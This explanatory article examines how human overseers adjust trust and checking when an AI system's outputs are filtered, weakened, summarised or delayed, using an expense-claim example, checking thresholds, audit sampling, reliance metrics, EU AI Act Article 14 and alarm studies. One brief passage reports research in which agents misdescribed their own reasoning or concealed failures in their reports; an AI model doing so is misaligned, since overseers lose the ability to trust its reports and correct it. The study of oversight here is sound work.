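# How human overseers adjust trust and checking when AI outputs are filtered, weakened or summarised

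## What an overseer sees of an AI system's work

An overseer is anyone who monitors an AI system's work and can accept, check, correct or stop it. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans alongside a diagnostic program and a programmer who supervises a coding agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps and chooses its own tools. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight* defines oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks to sufficiently reduce their risks. The report came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers.

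Overseers seldom see all of an AI system's work. They usually rely on alarms triggered at a set threshold, confidence scores, summaries or weekly reports. Each of these changes what an overseer can know, and a sensible overseer would adjust how much they check in response. Researchers have studied whether people do so, and by the right amount, in aviation, medicine and economics, and more recently in work on language models.

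### A thousand expense claims

A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to handle its expense claims. The agent reads employees' receipts, fills in the forms and submits them for payment. In one month it files 1,000 claims, 40 of which are wrong because it misread a currency, claimed the same dinner twice or recorded headphones as travel. A finance officer oversees the agent. The raw record is everything the agent produced or did, including the claims and receipts and every step, failed attempt and working note. With the whole record and unlimited time, the officer could in principle find all 40 errors. In practice, she sees an altered version of the record, which can be altered in five ways.

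The company might install a filter, which is a rule or model that determines which items reach the overseer. Suppose it passes on 50 suspicious-looking claims out of 1,000, and 30 of the 50 are wrong. The officer now sees an error rate of 60 per cent. The rate is 4 per cent in the raw record and about 1 per cent, or 10 errors, among the 950 claims she never sees. If she knows the filter's rule (every claim above €500, say), she can reason about the claims it holds back. Otherwise, she can infer very little about them from the 50 she sees.

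Attenuation leaves every claim visible but weakens a signal, so that the signal separates good outputs from bad ones less well. Suppose the agent's software gives each claim a confidence score, and most of the wrong claims score between 50 and 70 while most of the sound ones score above 90. An overseer who saw these scores would know which claims to check first. But the screen shows a green tick for every score above 50, so nearly all the claims, right and wrong, get the same tick. A milder form of attenuation rescales the scores to between 90 and 99. This keeps their order, so a reader could still sort by score, but a 91 doesn't look much like a warning next to a 98.

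The officer may instead get a summary: "1,000 claims filed, 12 currency corrections made, no open issues." In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption. Someone examines the evidence and passes on only a conclusion, without any of the doubts the evidence would have raised. The next person up can no longer assess the evidence and has to judge how reliable the sender is instead. March and Simon were writing about people in offices, but the officer's summary may come from the same agent she is supposed to be checking.

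Selective presentation means showing part of the evidence, chosen by a rule the overseer may not know. For example, the officer opens a claim for a €180 client dinner. Her screen shows the receipt and the paragraph of company policy that allows client dinners, but not a second claim for the same table on the same evening. Everything on the screen is true and supports approval. Filtering selects among claims rather than among the facts relevant to a claim, though the distinction is less clear when nobody has told the officer how the filter works.

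The last alteration is delay. The company pays on Monday, and the officer receives the full record on Friday. She may find all 40 errors, but by then she cannot stop the payments and has to ask for the money back. The agent may also have repeated the same currency mistake in the next batch.

According to Langer and colleagues, effective oversight depends on epistemic access (the person can find out what they need to know), causal power (they can change what happens), self-control and fitting intentions. The filter, the green ticks, the summary and the one-sided screen all reduce the officer's epistemic access, while delay mostly reduces her causal power. Real arrangements tend to combine several of these, such as a filter that passes on 50 claims, each with a two-line summary, at the end of the day.

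### Why anyone alters the record

Showing an overseer only part of an AI system's work is not necessarily an abuse, because there is often too much to review. At three minutes a claim, the officer would need 50 hours just to check the finished forms for 1,000 claims. If the agent took 30 steps over each claim, the record would also contain 30,000 steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes what an agent's overseer would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it picks and the inputs it gives them, its plans, its exchanges with other software modules, and its final output. Agents generate all this faster than a person can meaningfully review it.

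Overseers also run out of attention, often before they run out of time. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face one permission prompt after another stop looking closely at what they approve. Their position paper bases some of its evidence on users' own accounts, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is. If they are right, showing people more does not necessarily improve oversight, and an officer given 50 well-chosen claims may catch more errors than one given 30,000 log entries.

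Confidentiality is another reason to limit what an overseer sees. A receipt can reveal a medical appointment, or a trip to a city where the company is quietly negotiating a merger, and there are good reasons to keep such things from the person checking expenses. Langer and colleagues report that one of the seminar's working groups listed privacy among the technical challenges of oversight and asked for solutions that are also cost-effective. Cost is also a major reason. A legal scholar at the same seminar pointed out that monitoring can cover every output or only selected samples, and samples are cheaper. Another group considered a remote overseer who is responsible for a whole fleet of self-driving vehicles and does not watch them continuously. The vehicles escalate critical situations but make time-critical decisions themselves. This filtering makes it possible for one person to oversee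 the fleet.

Some alteration happens without anyone deciding on it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misdescribed their own reasoning or produced reports that concealed failures. This matters most when the overseer reads only the agent's own summary.

### Trust, reliance, scrutiny and recalibration

Trust is the overseer's belief about how likely the system is to be right. Reliance is acting on an output without checking it, whatever the overseer believes. Scrutiny is the effort spent checking, which an observer can measure in minutes spent, records opened or tests run. Everyday speech doesn't separate these clearly ("she trusts it" often just means "she doesn't check it"), but the research is hard to follow without distinguishing them.

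Suppose the officer thinks poorly of the agent and believes that one claim in ten is wrong, when the true figure is one in 25. On the last afternoon of the month, 300 claims are waiting and she has to fill in a form to reject one, so she clicks "approve" 300 times. She relies on the agent completely despite her low trust in it. A colleague considers the agent close to perfect but opens every claim above €2,000, because the external auditors will ask about those. A prediction based on a trust questionnaire would favour the officer to catch a bad claim, when her colleague is more likely to catch one.

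The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on automation. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of work from psychology, sociology and management, Lee and See (2004) found that earlier writers had used "trust" for a belief, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour. They separated these using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For Lee and See, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Reliance also depends on workload, the operator's confidence in their own skill, the time available and the effort of acting, so trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable,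 which is broader than a belief about accuracy. Treating trust as only a belief about accuracy loses some of the feeling that Lee and See thought important, but it makes it possible to compare trust with an error rate and see whether it is too high.

Overseers can trust automation too much or too little, and they can also rely on it too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave these failures of reliance the names still used today, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation, which they traced commonly to false alarms. False alarms multiply when designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. Lee and See give an example of each failure. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated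 navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, written for the US Army Research Laboratory, also interpreted the existing research as showing that both failures happen often.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for automating a function without regard to its effect on the people around it, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the automation. The officer's screen may well have come about this way, if an engineer built the log for debugging and someone else later added a green tick on top.

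Automation bias is a more specific failure than misuse. It means accepting a wrong output because a machine produced it, or overlooking a problem because a machine didn't flag it. The officer makes the first error when she approves the duplicate dinner because the agent filed it, and the second when she assumes that the 950 unflagged claims are fine because no flag appeared. The second error is especially important when outputs are filtered.

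Lee and See's remedy is trust that fits what the machine can do, and they describe the fit in three ways. Calibration is how well the level of trust matches the machine's capability. Resolution is how finely trust follows changes in capability. It is poor if the agent's accuracy falls from 99 to 80 per cent but the officer's confidence falls by only a point or two. Specificity is whether the officer trusts the right parts of the system at the right times. An officer with high specificity might rely on the agent for taxi receipts but doubt it on foreign hotel bills, and doubt all its work in the week after a software update.

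When information is altered, the overseer no longer observes the AI system's capability. Suppose the officer used to receive a random handful of claims and now receives the 50 that the filter flags. The share of errors she sees jumps from about 4 per cent to 60, although the agent works exactly as it did before. If she then loses confidence in the agent, she has followed the evidence she saw but reached the wrong conclusion about the agent. She is probably right to look harder at each flagged claim. What she should do about the other 950 depends on how many errors the filter misses and on what a check and a wrong payment each cost. If she receives the cheerful summary instead, her trust may rise although she has learned almost nothing.

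Recalibration here means any change in an overseer's trust or scrutiny that follows a change in what the overseer is shown. It includes changes for the worse, and cases where only trust or only scrutiny changes. For example, an officer may lose faith in the agent but go on approving its work at the same speed.

Lee and See note that trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. Each of the five alterations makes direct observation harder or too late. They therefore push overseers to depend on trust when the evidence for it has become less reliable.

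### What the law asks

Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively while those systems are in use. According to the National Law Review, these include AI systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system that ranks job applicants would therefore be covered, but an agent that files ordinary expense claims probably would not.

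The European Commission's *Article 14*, in a version consolidated to 27 July 2026, requires the provider to supply the system so that its overseers can understand its capacities and limits, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. These duties apply as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

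This duty concerns awareness, and an overseer can be aware without checking anything. The officer with 300 claims in her queue knows that she is approving them blind. Article 14 does require checking in one case, since nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Law enforcement and border authorities are exempt where the law considers this rule disproportionate. For all other high-risk systems, the article concerns what overseers are able to do. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also identifies difficulties in enforcing a requirement of awareness.

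The wording also fits one half of automation bias better than the other, because it refers to relying on output that a system produced, and a claim that a filter held back gives the overseer no output to rely on. One could answer that showing nothing is itself an output, or that nobody can "duly monitor" a system without knowing what the filter removes. Both readings seem possible. Article 14 does not expressly entitle an overseer to see the raw record or the rule used to select from it. At the seminar that Langer and colleagues report, the legal speaker noted that the oversight duties do not cover systems intended only for "a preparatory task" and asked how to interpret that exception. A program that only sorts or shortens material for a human decision-maker might seem preparatory, even though it determines what that person sees.

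None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. It did not change the wording of Article 14, which now applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the EU's product-safety laws, such as AI in medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

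## How much checking is warranted, and how to measure whether people do it

The AI Act requires that overseers be able to check an AI system's work but doesn't specify how much they should check. Factory managers face a similar question about parts from a supplier, and their answer applies to AI outputs with a few changes.

### The checking threshold

Suppose an output is wrong with probability p, a check costs k in money or time, and a wrong output that goes through causes a loss L. Suppose also that a check always finds the error and prevents the whole loss. Leaving the output unchecked costs p × L on average, so a check is worth making when p × L exceeds k, or:

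p > k / L

The right-hand side is the checking threshold. If a batch of 1,000 outputs contains 100 wrong ones, a check costs 1 and a missed error costs 20, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent, and the error rate is 10 per cent. The overseer should check everything, at a cost of 1,000, because letting everything through would cost 2,000. If only 40 outputs were wrong, as in the month of expense claims, letting everything through would cost 800, so she should check none.

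If all the outputs look alike to the overseer, she does best to check either all of them or none. In the batch with 100 errors, every check, from first to last, adds 1 to her total loss and prevents an average loss of 2, so checking them all is best. W. Edwards Deming described this all-or-none rule for factories in his book *Out of the Crisis*. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists the assumptions behind it: the manufacturer considers one kind of part, tests every finished product, and has replacements for defective parts. A defective part always makes the product fail the test, and a sound part never does.

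These assumptions often fail in AI oversight. There may be no final test, so an expense claim paid in error may never come to light. L is then the full harm of the error, which is harder to estimate than a repair bill. Checks can also miss errors. If a check finds only a share s of them, and finding an error prevents only a share r of the loss, the threshold becomes k / (s × r × L). For an overseer who catches 70 per cent of the errors she looks at, the threshold rises from 5 to 7.1 per cent. A tired overseer, who misses more errors, therefore has reason to check less, although giving her a rest or a better tool would usually be wiser.

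### What a filter changes

A filter splits the batch into two groups with different error rates, and the overseer should compare each group's rate with the threshold. Suppose a good filter flags 80 of the 100 wrong outputs and mistakenly flags 90 of the 900 right ones. A weak filter makes the same 90 false flags but flags only 40 of the wrong outputs.

| Group | Outputs | Wrong | Error rate | Cost of checking all | Loss from checking none |
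|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole batch | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Good filter, flagged | 170 | 80 | 47% | 170 | 1,600 |
| Good filter, unflagged | 830 | 20 | 2.4% | 830 | 400 |
| Weak filter, flagged | 130 | 40 | 31% | 130 | 800 |
| Weak filter, unflagged | 870 | 60 | 6.9% | 870 | 1,200 |

With the good filter, the overseer should check only the 170 flagged outputs. Her total loss, counting both checks and missed errors, falls from 1,000 to 570. The 20 errors she misses account for 400 of that. With the weak filter, 6.9 per cent of the unflagged outputs are wrong, so she should still check everything. If she checked only the flagged outputs, her loss would be 1,330 (130 from the checks and 1,200 from missed errors), compared with 1,000 if she ignored the filter.

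The right adjustment therefore depends on whether an overseer receives flagged or unflagged outputs, so telling overseers only that the system now has a filter is not enough. Someone who receives the outputs flagged by the good filter should expect nearly half of them to be wrong and examine each one closely. Someone who receives the unflagged outputs should check less than before.

An overseer also cannot learn how many errors a filter misses by studying only the outputs it flags. If she examines all 170 flagged outputs and finds 80 wrong, the whole batch could contain 100 errors or 200. The error rate among the unflagged outputs would be 2.4 per cent in the first case and 14.5 per cent in the second.

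### Audit samples

To estimate the miss rate, someone has to draw a random audit sample of outputs, including ones the filter let pass, and check it against the raw record. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter on quality control, applies this method to administrative records as well as components. It also notes that a company can be sure every item meets the standard only by inspecting them all.

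A modest random sample can still test whether the error rate among unflagged outputs is below the threshold. If 5 per cent of them were wrong, the probability of drawing 59 in a row without an error would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9 per cent. So 59 checks that find no errors support the claim "under 5 per cent wrong" at 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a filter leaving 5 per cent or more wrong would pass such an audit less than one time in 20. The confidence level is not the probability that the claim is true. Supporting "under 1 per cent" at the same confidence takes 299 checks without an error.

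A good filter can easily fail this test. The one in the table leaves 2.4 per cent wrong, well under the threshold, but an audit of 59 would still find at least one error about three times in four. A filter with one error in the sample may still be good, but the overseer then needs 93 checks, with no more than one error among them, to support the same claim.

Most of these checks would fail the threshold test individually, because each costs more than the loss it can be expected to prevent. They are worth making because the overseer learns from them what to do with the other 800 or so outputs. Wrongly relying on the weak filter costs an extra 330 on every batch, compared with 59 for the audit. The outputs to check have to be chosen at random, because opening the claims that look odd may catch more errors but doesn't reveal the error rate among the rest.

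### Summaries and delays

Suppose the overseer receives a short summary of each output in the original batch. The summary mentions an existing problem half the time and never invents one. Of the 100 wrong outputs, 50 come with a warning. The other 950 outputs all have clean summaries, and 50 of them are wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance of error after a clean summary is

(0.10 × 0.5) / (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) = 5.3 per cent

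A clean summary lowers the chance of error from 10 per cent to 5.3 per cent, which is still above the threshold. The overseer should therefore check the 950 outputs with clean summaries, at a cost of 950, to avoid a loss of 1,000. The margin is small, and she could skip the checks if the summaries mentioned just over 53 per cent of the problems. If they mentioned only one problem in five, 8.2 per cent of the outputs with clean summaries would be wrong, and skipping the checks would cost 1,600, compared with 980 for doing them. She can't learn which of these situations she is in by reading more summaries, so she needs an audit sample here too.

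Delay raises the threshold. If a late check recovers only half the loss, r is one half and the threshold doubles to 10 per cent. The unfiltered batch is exactly at that threshold, so checking everything late costs 1,000 and leaves 1,000 unrecoverable, for the same total of 2,000 as checking nothing. But this calculation counts only the current batch. A late check that exposes a currency mistake may also stop the agent from repeating it next week, which can justify some checks that would recover less than they cost.

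### When less information is worth more

One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by merging, deleting or adding random noise, without learning anything more about the truth. A summary or a filtered list is a garbling of the raw record because it contains nothing that was not already there. In a theorem that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), a garbled signal is never worth more than the original, whatever the decision or the stakes. This is because a person with the original could always garble it herself and then act as the reader of the garbled version would. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains that the converse also holds. If every Bayesian decision-maker does at least as well with one signal as with another, the second must be a garbling of the first.

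Many pairs of signals can't be ranked in this way. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that with only two possible states, such as right and wrong, the comparison depends only on the two kinds of error. The good filter in the table misses fewer errors than the weak one and raises no more false flags, so it is at least as useful to every overseer. Suppose a jumpy filter flags 95 of the wrong outputs but also 400 of the right ones. At a loss of 20 per missed error, the total loss is 570 with the good filter and 595 with the jumpy one. If the loss per missed error doubles to 40, the totals are 970 and 695, and the jumpy filter is better.

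Blackwell's result assumes that the reader can use both signals without spending time or effort, but an overseer can't. With time for 170 checks, she would find about 17 errors by opening outputs at random from the full record, and 80 by opening the ones the good filter flags. The full record contains more information, but she doesn't have time to extract it. A filter or summary is useful to her when the reading time it saves is worth more than the evidence it loses.

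The same reasoning applies to explanations of AI advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that an explanation adds no information to the case and the AI's recommendation, so it would not change the action of a perfectly rational reader who already had both. If explanations help real people, they must do so by making something easier to notice or work out.

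### Discrimination and leaning

To find out whether an overseer checks well, a researcher needs to know which outputs were wrong. The two basic measures are then the share of right outputs she accepts, H, and the share of wrong outputs she accepts, F. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, combines them into two further numbers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

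c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50 per cent) is 0 and z(90 per cent) is about 1.28. The first number, d′, measures discrimination, or how well she tells right outputs from wrong ones. The second, the response criterion, is negative if she leans towards accepting outputs and positive if she leans towards rejecting them.

Suppose one overseer accepts 90 per cent of right outputs and 50 per cent of wrong ones. Her d′ is 1.28 and her criterion is −0.64. Another accepts 74 per cent of right outputs and 26 per cent of wrong ones, for a d′ of 1.29 and a criterion of 0. The second overseer stops many more errors and might look like the better checker. But the two discriminate almost equally well, and she stops more errors only because she rejects more of everything. (The formulas assume that the evidence for right and for wrong outputs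 follows normal curves of equal spread, and they break down when someone accepts all or none of a group.)

In experiments, interventions meant to help people tell right AI advice from wrong often only change how much of it they follow. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that natural-language explanations raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and 3.8 with the other. But people followed both right and wrong advice more often, with no measurable difference between the two increases, and the paper warns against reading the gain as better discrimination. Following more advice of both kinds raises the rate of appropriate reliance whenever enough of the advice is right. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) draws a similar lesson from an earlier test of three interventions, all of which reduced overreliance in at least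 some set-ups but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

An overseer can be right to become more or less willing to reject outputs even if her ability to spot errors has not improved. For example, when a filter raises the error rate among the outputs she sees from 10 to 47 per cent, she should become more willing to reject them.

Expected calibration error measures how far stated confidence departs from actual accuracy. A researcher sorts the outputs into bands by confidence, takes the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the outputs. If half the outputs have a confidence of 95 per cent but only 85 per cent of them are right, and the other half have a confidence of 75 per cent and 75 per cent of them are right, the error is 5 percentage points. The measure works for a system's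 scores and for an overseer's estimates. A low value doesn't show that an overseer can find errors. If she says "90 per cent" about every output in a batch where 90 per cent are right, her calibration error is zero, but she hasn't identified any of the wrong ones.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Research on AI advice usually counts reliance as appropriate when people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, objected that people may accept right advice only because they had already reached the same answer. They therefore ask each person for an answer before showing the advice, and count only the cases where the advice could have corrected or misled the person:

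Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to right advice / cases where the person was first wrong and the advice right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = refusals of wrong advice / cases where the person was first right and the advice wrong

Schemmer and colleagues tried this on 200 online participants, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the 16 reviews so that the AI was right on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. Highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6 to 38.9 per cent, a borderline significant result (p = 0.05). RSR fell from 71.9 to 69.5 per cent, which could easily be chance.

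The authors concluded from the high RSR that people without highlighting could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. A comparison of the two rates suggests otherwise. An RSR of 71.9 per cent means that these people switched to wrong advice 28 per cent of the time, and they switched to right advice 30 per cent of the time. Treating the two rates as F and H gives a d′ of about 0.04, or almost no discrimination. These people mostly stuck to their first answer. With highlighting the figure is about 0.23, which is better but still low. (Both values come from group averages, so they are rough.)

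Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. Ten used RAIR, and 20 asked participants for a decision before showing them the advice. This design suits a doctor who can form her own diagnosis first, but not a finance officer checking 1,000 expense claims prepared by an agent, because she wouldn't fill them in herself first. For much oversight work, researchers therefore have to measure how often people accept right and wrong outputs instead. Also, 20 of the 22 studies used novices, so most participants were not overseers of any kind.

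Guo and colleagues approach the problem through payoffs. They define reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They then compare the person's score, B, with three others. R₀ is the better of always following the AI and always following the human. R is the best score anyone could reach by choosing case by case. Rₘ is the best score available to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as this person does, but in the right cases. Two losses follow:

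Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. The AI has a 90 per cent chance of being right on 50 of the questions and a 30 per cent chance on the other 50. Always following the AI gives 60 correct answers on average, and following it only on the first 50 gives 80, the best possible expected score. The person follows it on 40 of the first 50 and 30 of the others, for an expected score of 60. If she had still followed it 70 times, but on all of the first 50 and 20 of the others, her expected score would have been 72. Her reliance loss is the gap between 80 and 72, and her discrimination loss is the gap between 72 and 60. Each is divided by the 20 points between always following the AI and the best possible score, which gives 0.4 and 0.6. She follows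 the AI too often, but she loses more by choosing the wrong questions on which to follow it, and overall she does no better than if she had always followed it.

Guo and colleagues applied this to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues had people answer law-school admission questions with AI help. Explanations didn't clearly improve people's performance, and Bansal's team suspected that the explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI more than was ideal, but found that this caused little loss and that most of the loss was discrimination loss. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfect decision-maker would have gained little by consulting them. Such an experiment can't show much about whether people add anything to an AI.

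The estimates depend on the benchmark. For their main results, Guo and colleagues gave the ideal decision-maker credit for knowing the answer to each distinct case, which overstates what anyone could achieve and so inflates the losses. They report that a more cautious benchmark supported the same conclusions. Their payoffs also don't account for the time spent reading, so an overseer who rightly skips a check because it isn't worth the time may still be scored as having a discrimination loss.

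### Trust ratings, approval rates and traces

Asking people how much they trust a system is easier than any of this, and their answers are informative. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) had doctors diagnose a series of cases with a simulated AI assistant and rate their trust after each one. The doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

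Trust ratings are a poor substitute for watching what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they followed the AI. Schemmer and colleagues found average trust of 4.45 out of 7 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, although people behaved differently in the two groups.

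*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) shows why we can't infer from a high trust rating that people rarely check. In the study, 56 people, mostly computing students, inspected AI answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, they rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, on a similar task, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the result, or delegate fully. People were more willing to delegate when their trust was higher than usual for them. But in the 217 trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, they chose to verify 146 times and to delegate 45 times. Willingness to delegate also rose over the session, even after adjusting for trust. These were stated intentions, and people may verify less in practice.

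Approval rates describe real behaviour and are easy to log, for example in a coding tool, but they can be even more misleading. In a batch with 900 right and 100 wrong outputs, a perfect overseer approves 90 per cent, but so does someone who approves 90 per cent at random and lets through about 90 errors. The rate also changes with the mix of outputs. The overseer who accepts 90 per cent of right outputs and 50 per cent of wrong ones would approve 86 per cent of the whole batch, 89 per cent of what the good filter leaves unflagged and 71 per cent of what it flags. An observer might conclude that the filter had made her more careful, even though she still accepted right and wrong outputs at the same rates as before.

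Behavioural traces, such as clicks, scrolling and time spent, come closer to measuring scrutiny. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged the behaviour of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted errors in the chatbot's answers. People who let fewer errors into their final work tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit what they pasted. People who let in more skipped the initial reading and copied whole sections. Some of them hesitated and asked the chatbot follow-up questions but still accepted the false information, which would have counted as scrutiny if the researchers had measured only the number of questions or the time spent. Traces can show that people made an effort to check, but researchers need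 planted or independently known errors to tell whether the checking worked.

### Comparing observed with warranted changes

To judge how well an overseer recalibrates, a researcher needs her checking rate and the warranted rate, both before and after the information changes. Suppose she checks 60 per cent of the original batch, then 45 per cent of the outputs that a new filter leaves unflagged. If the filter is good, the warranted rate falls from 100 per cent to zero, apart from an audit sample, so she is right to check less but still checks far too much. If the filter is weak, the warranted rate stays at 100 per cent, and she should not have checked less.

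The cost of the gap shows how much it matters. If she picks her checks at random, checking 45 per cent of the good filter's unflagged outputs costs about 194 more than checking none. Checking only 45 per cent of the weak filter's unflagged outputs costs about 182 more than checking them all. Overchecking in the first case therefore costs about as much as underchecking in the second. Near the threshold, checking much more or less than is warranted adds little cost.

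The comparison also has to account for what the overseer could have known. If she has no audit sample and nobody tells her the filter's miss rate, she can't be expected to check at the rate the true figures warrant. A fairer standard is the amount of checking that minimises expected loss given what she has been told and can infer, and a study can report results against both standards. It also helps to ask her what share of the unseen outputs she thinks is wrong. If she says 2 per cent when the true figure is 7, she needs better information about the filter. If she says 7 per cent and still checks nothing, better information won't help, and the cause may be the time or effort a check takes.

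## Alarms and queues that pass on only suspicious cases

An alarm is the simplest kind of filter. It reduces a stream of measurements to sound or silence, and its designer decides how suspicious a measurement must be to trigger the alarm. In many workplaces the operator can still inspect the measurements. A pilot, for example, can read the gauge whether or not a warning sounds. Researchers can therefore compare how much operators check the measurements with how much checking the alarm warrants.

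### Sound and silence

How much to trust an alarm depends on how common faults are, as well as on the device. In a simulated chemical plant, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used an alarm that sounded for 80 per cent of faulty containers and 40 per cent of fault-free ones. The share of alarms that were true (the positive predictive value) was one in ten when about 5 per cent of containers were faulty, compared with nine in ten when about 82 per cent were faulty. The share of silences that were correct (the negative predictive value) was 98 per cent at the lower fault rate and 41 per cent at the higher one.

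Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, proposed that people respond separately to an alarm and to its silence. He called acting when the alarm sounds "compliance" and holding back while it is silent "reliance". Since "reliance" usually also covers following an alarm without checking it, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second response. In Meyer's experiment, students judged items in a simulated production line with the help of a warning indicator. They partly adjusted to how valid the warnings were, but kept responding to non-valid warnings until the end of the experiment. Those warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were part of the display the students were reading.

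If compliance with alarms and reliance on silence are separate responses, false alarms should reduce only compliance and missed faults should reduce only reliance. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this on 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials, and for three of the four groups a synthesised voice was meant to announce it. One voice was always right and the other two were right 60 per cent of the time. The researchers told students which kind of mistake to expect.

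| Voice | Discrimination (d′) | Average time to report a fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Missed 32 of 40 faults, no false alarms | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
| Caught all 40 faults, 32 false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

The two imperfect voices each made 32 mistakes, but false alarms hurt performance on the gauge task more. Students in the false-alarm group agreed with 93 per cent of the true alarms and 35 per cent of the false ones. They took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.37 seconds in the group whose voice never raised a false one. They were probably checking the gauge before they answered, which is reasonable when only 40 of 72 alarms are true.

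Their response to silence is harder to justify, because the false-alarm voice never missed a fault and they could have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke. Yet their joystick error was high even before any alarm, at 243, compared with 182 in the miss group (a difference that could be chance) and between 98 and 131 in the groups with a perfect voice or no voice. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms had reduced both compliance and reliance on silence. They also considered the more charitable explanation that students read the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm. This would have made some sense, because the voice spoke in 72 of 80 trials and was wrong nearly half the time. But preparing should also have sped up their decisions, which were in fact slower.

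Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, removed this difficulty by showing a red or green cue on every aided trial. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images and learned after each answer whether they had been right. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90 per cent of the time, while red cues were right 75 per cent of the time in one group and 95 per cent in the other. Students should have given green the same weight in both groups, but they used it when red was right 95 per cent of the time and showed no sign of using it when the figure was 75 per cent. In the other two groups, the researchers varied how often green was right and kept red constant, which had no measurable effect on how students responded to red.

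So false alarms can make people doubt the system's silence even when it is as trustworthy as before. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, and so stop relying on silence whenever they lose confidence in the system. The students in their study would also have done better by just following the cues. Even with the best cues, the students' final d′ was 2.39, while the cues alone would have given 3.03.

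False alarms are not always worse than misses. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested student pilots who monitored air traffic with an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. According to Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation reviewing this literature, the pilots did better when the aid made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each.

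### Matching the alarm, or checking it

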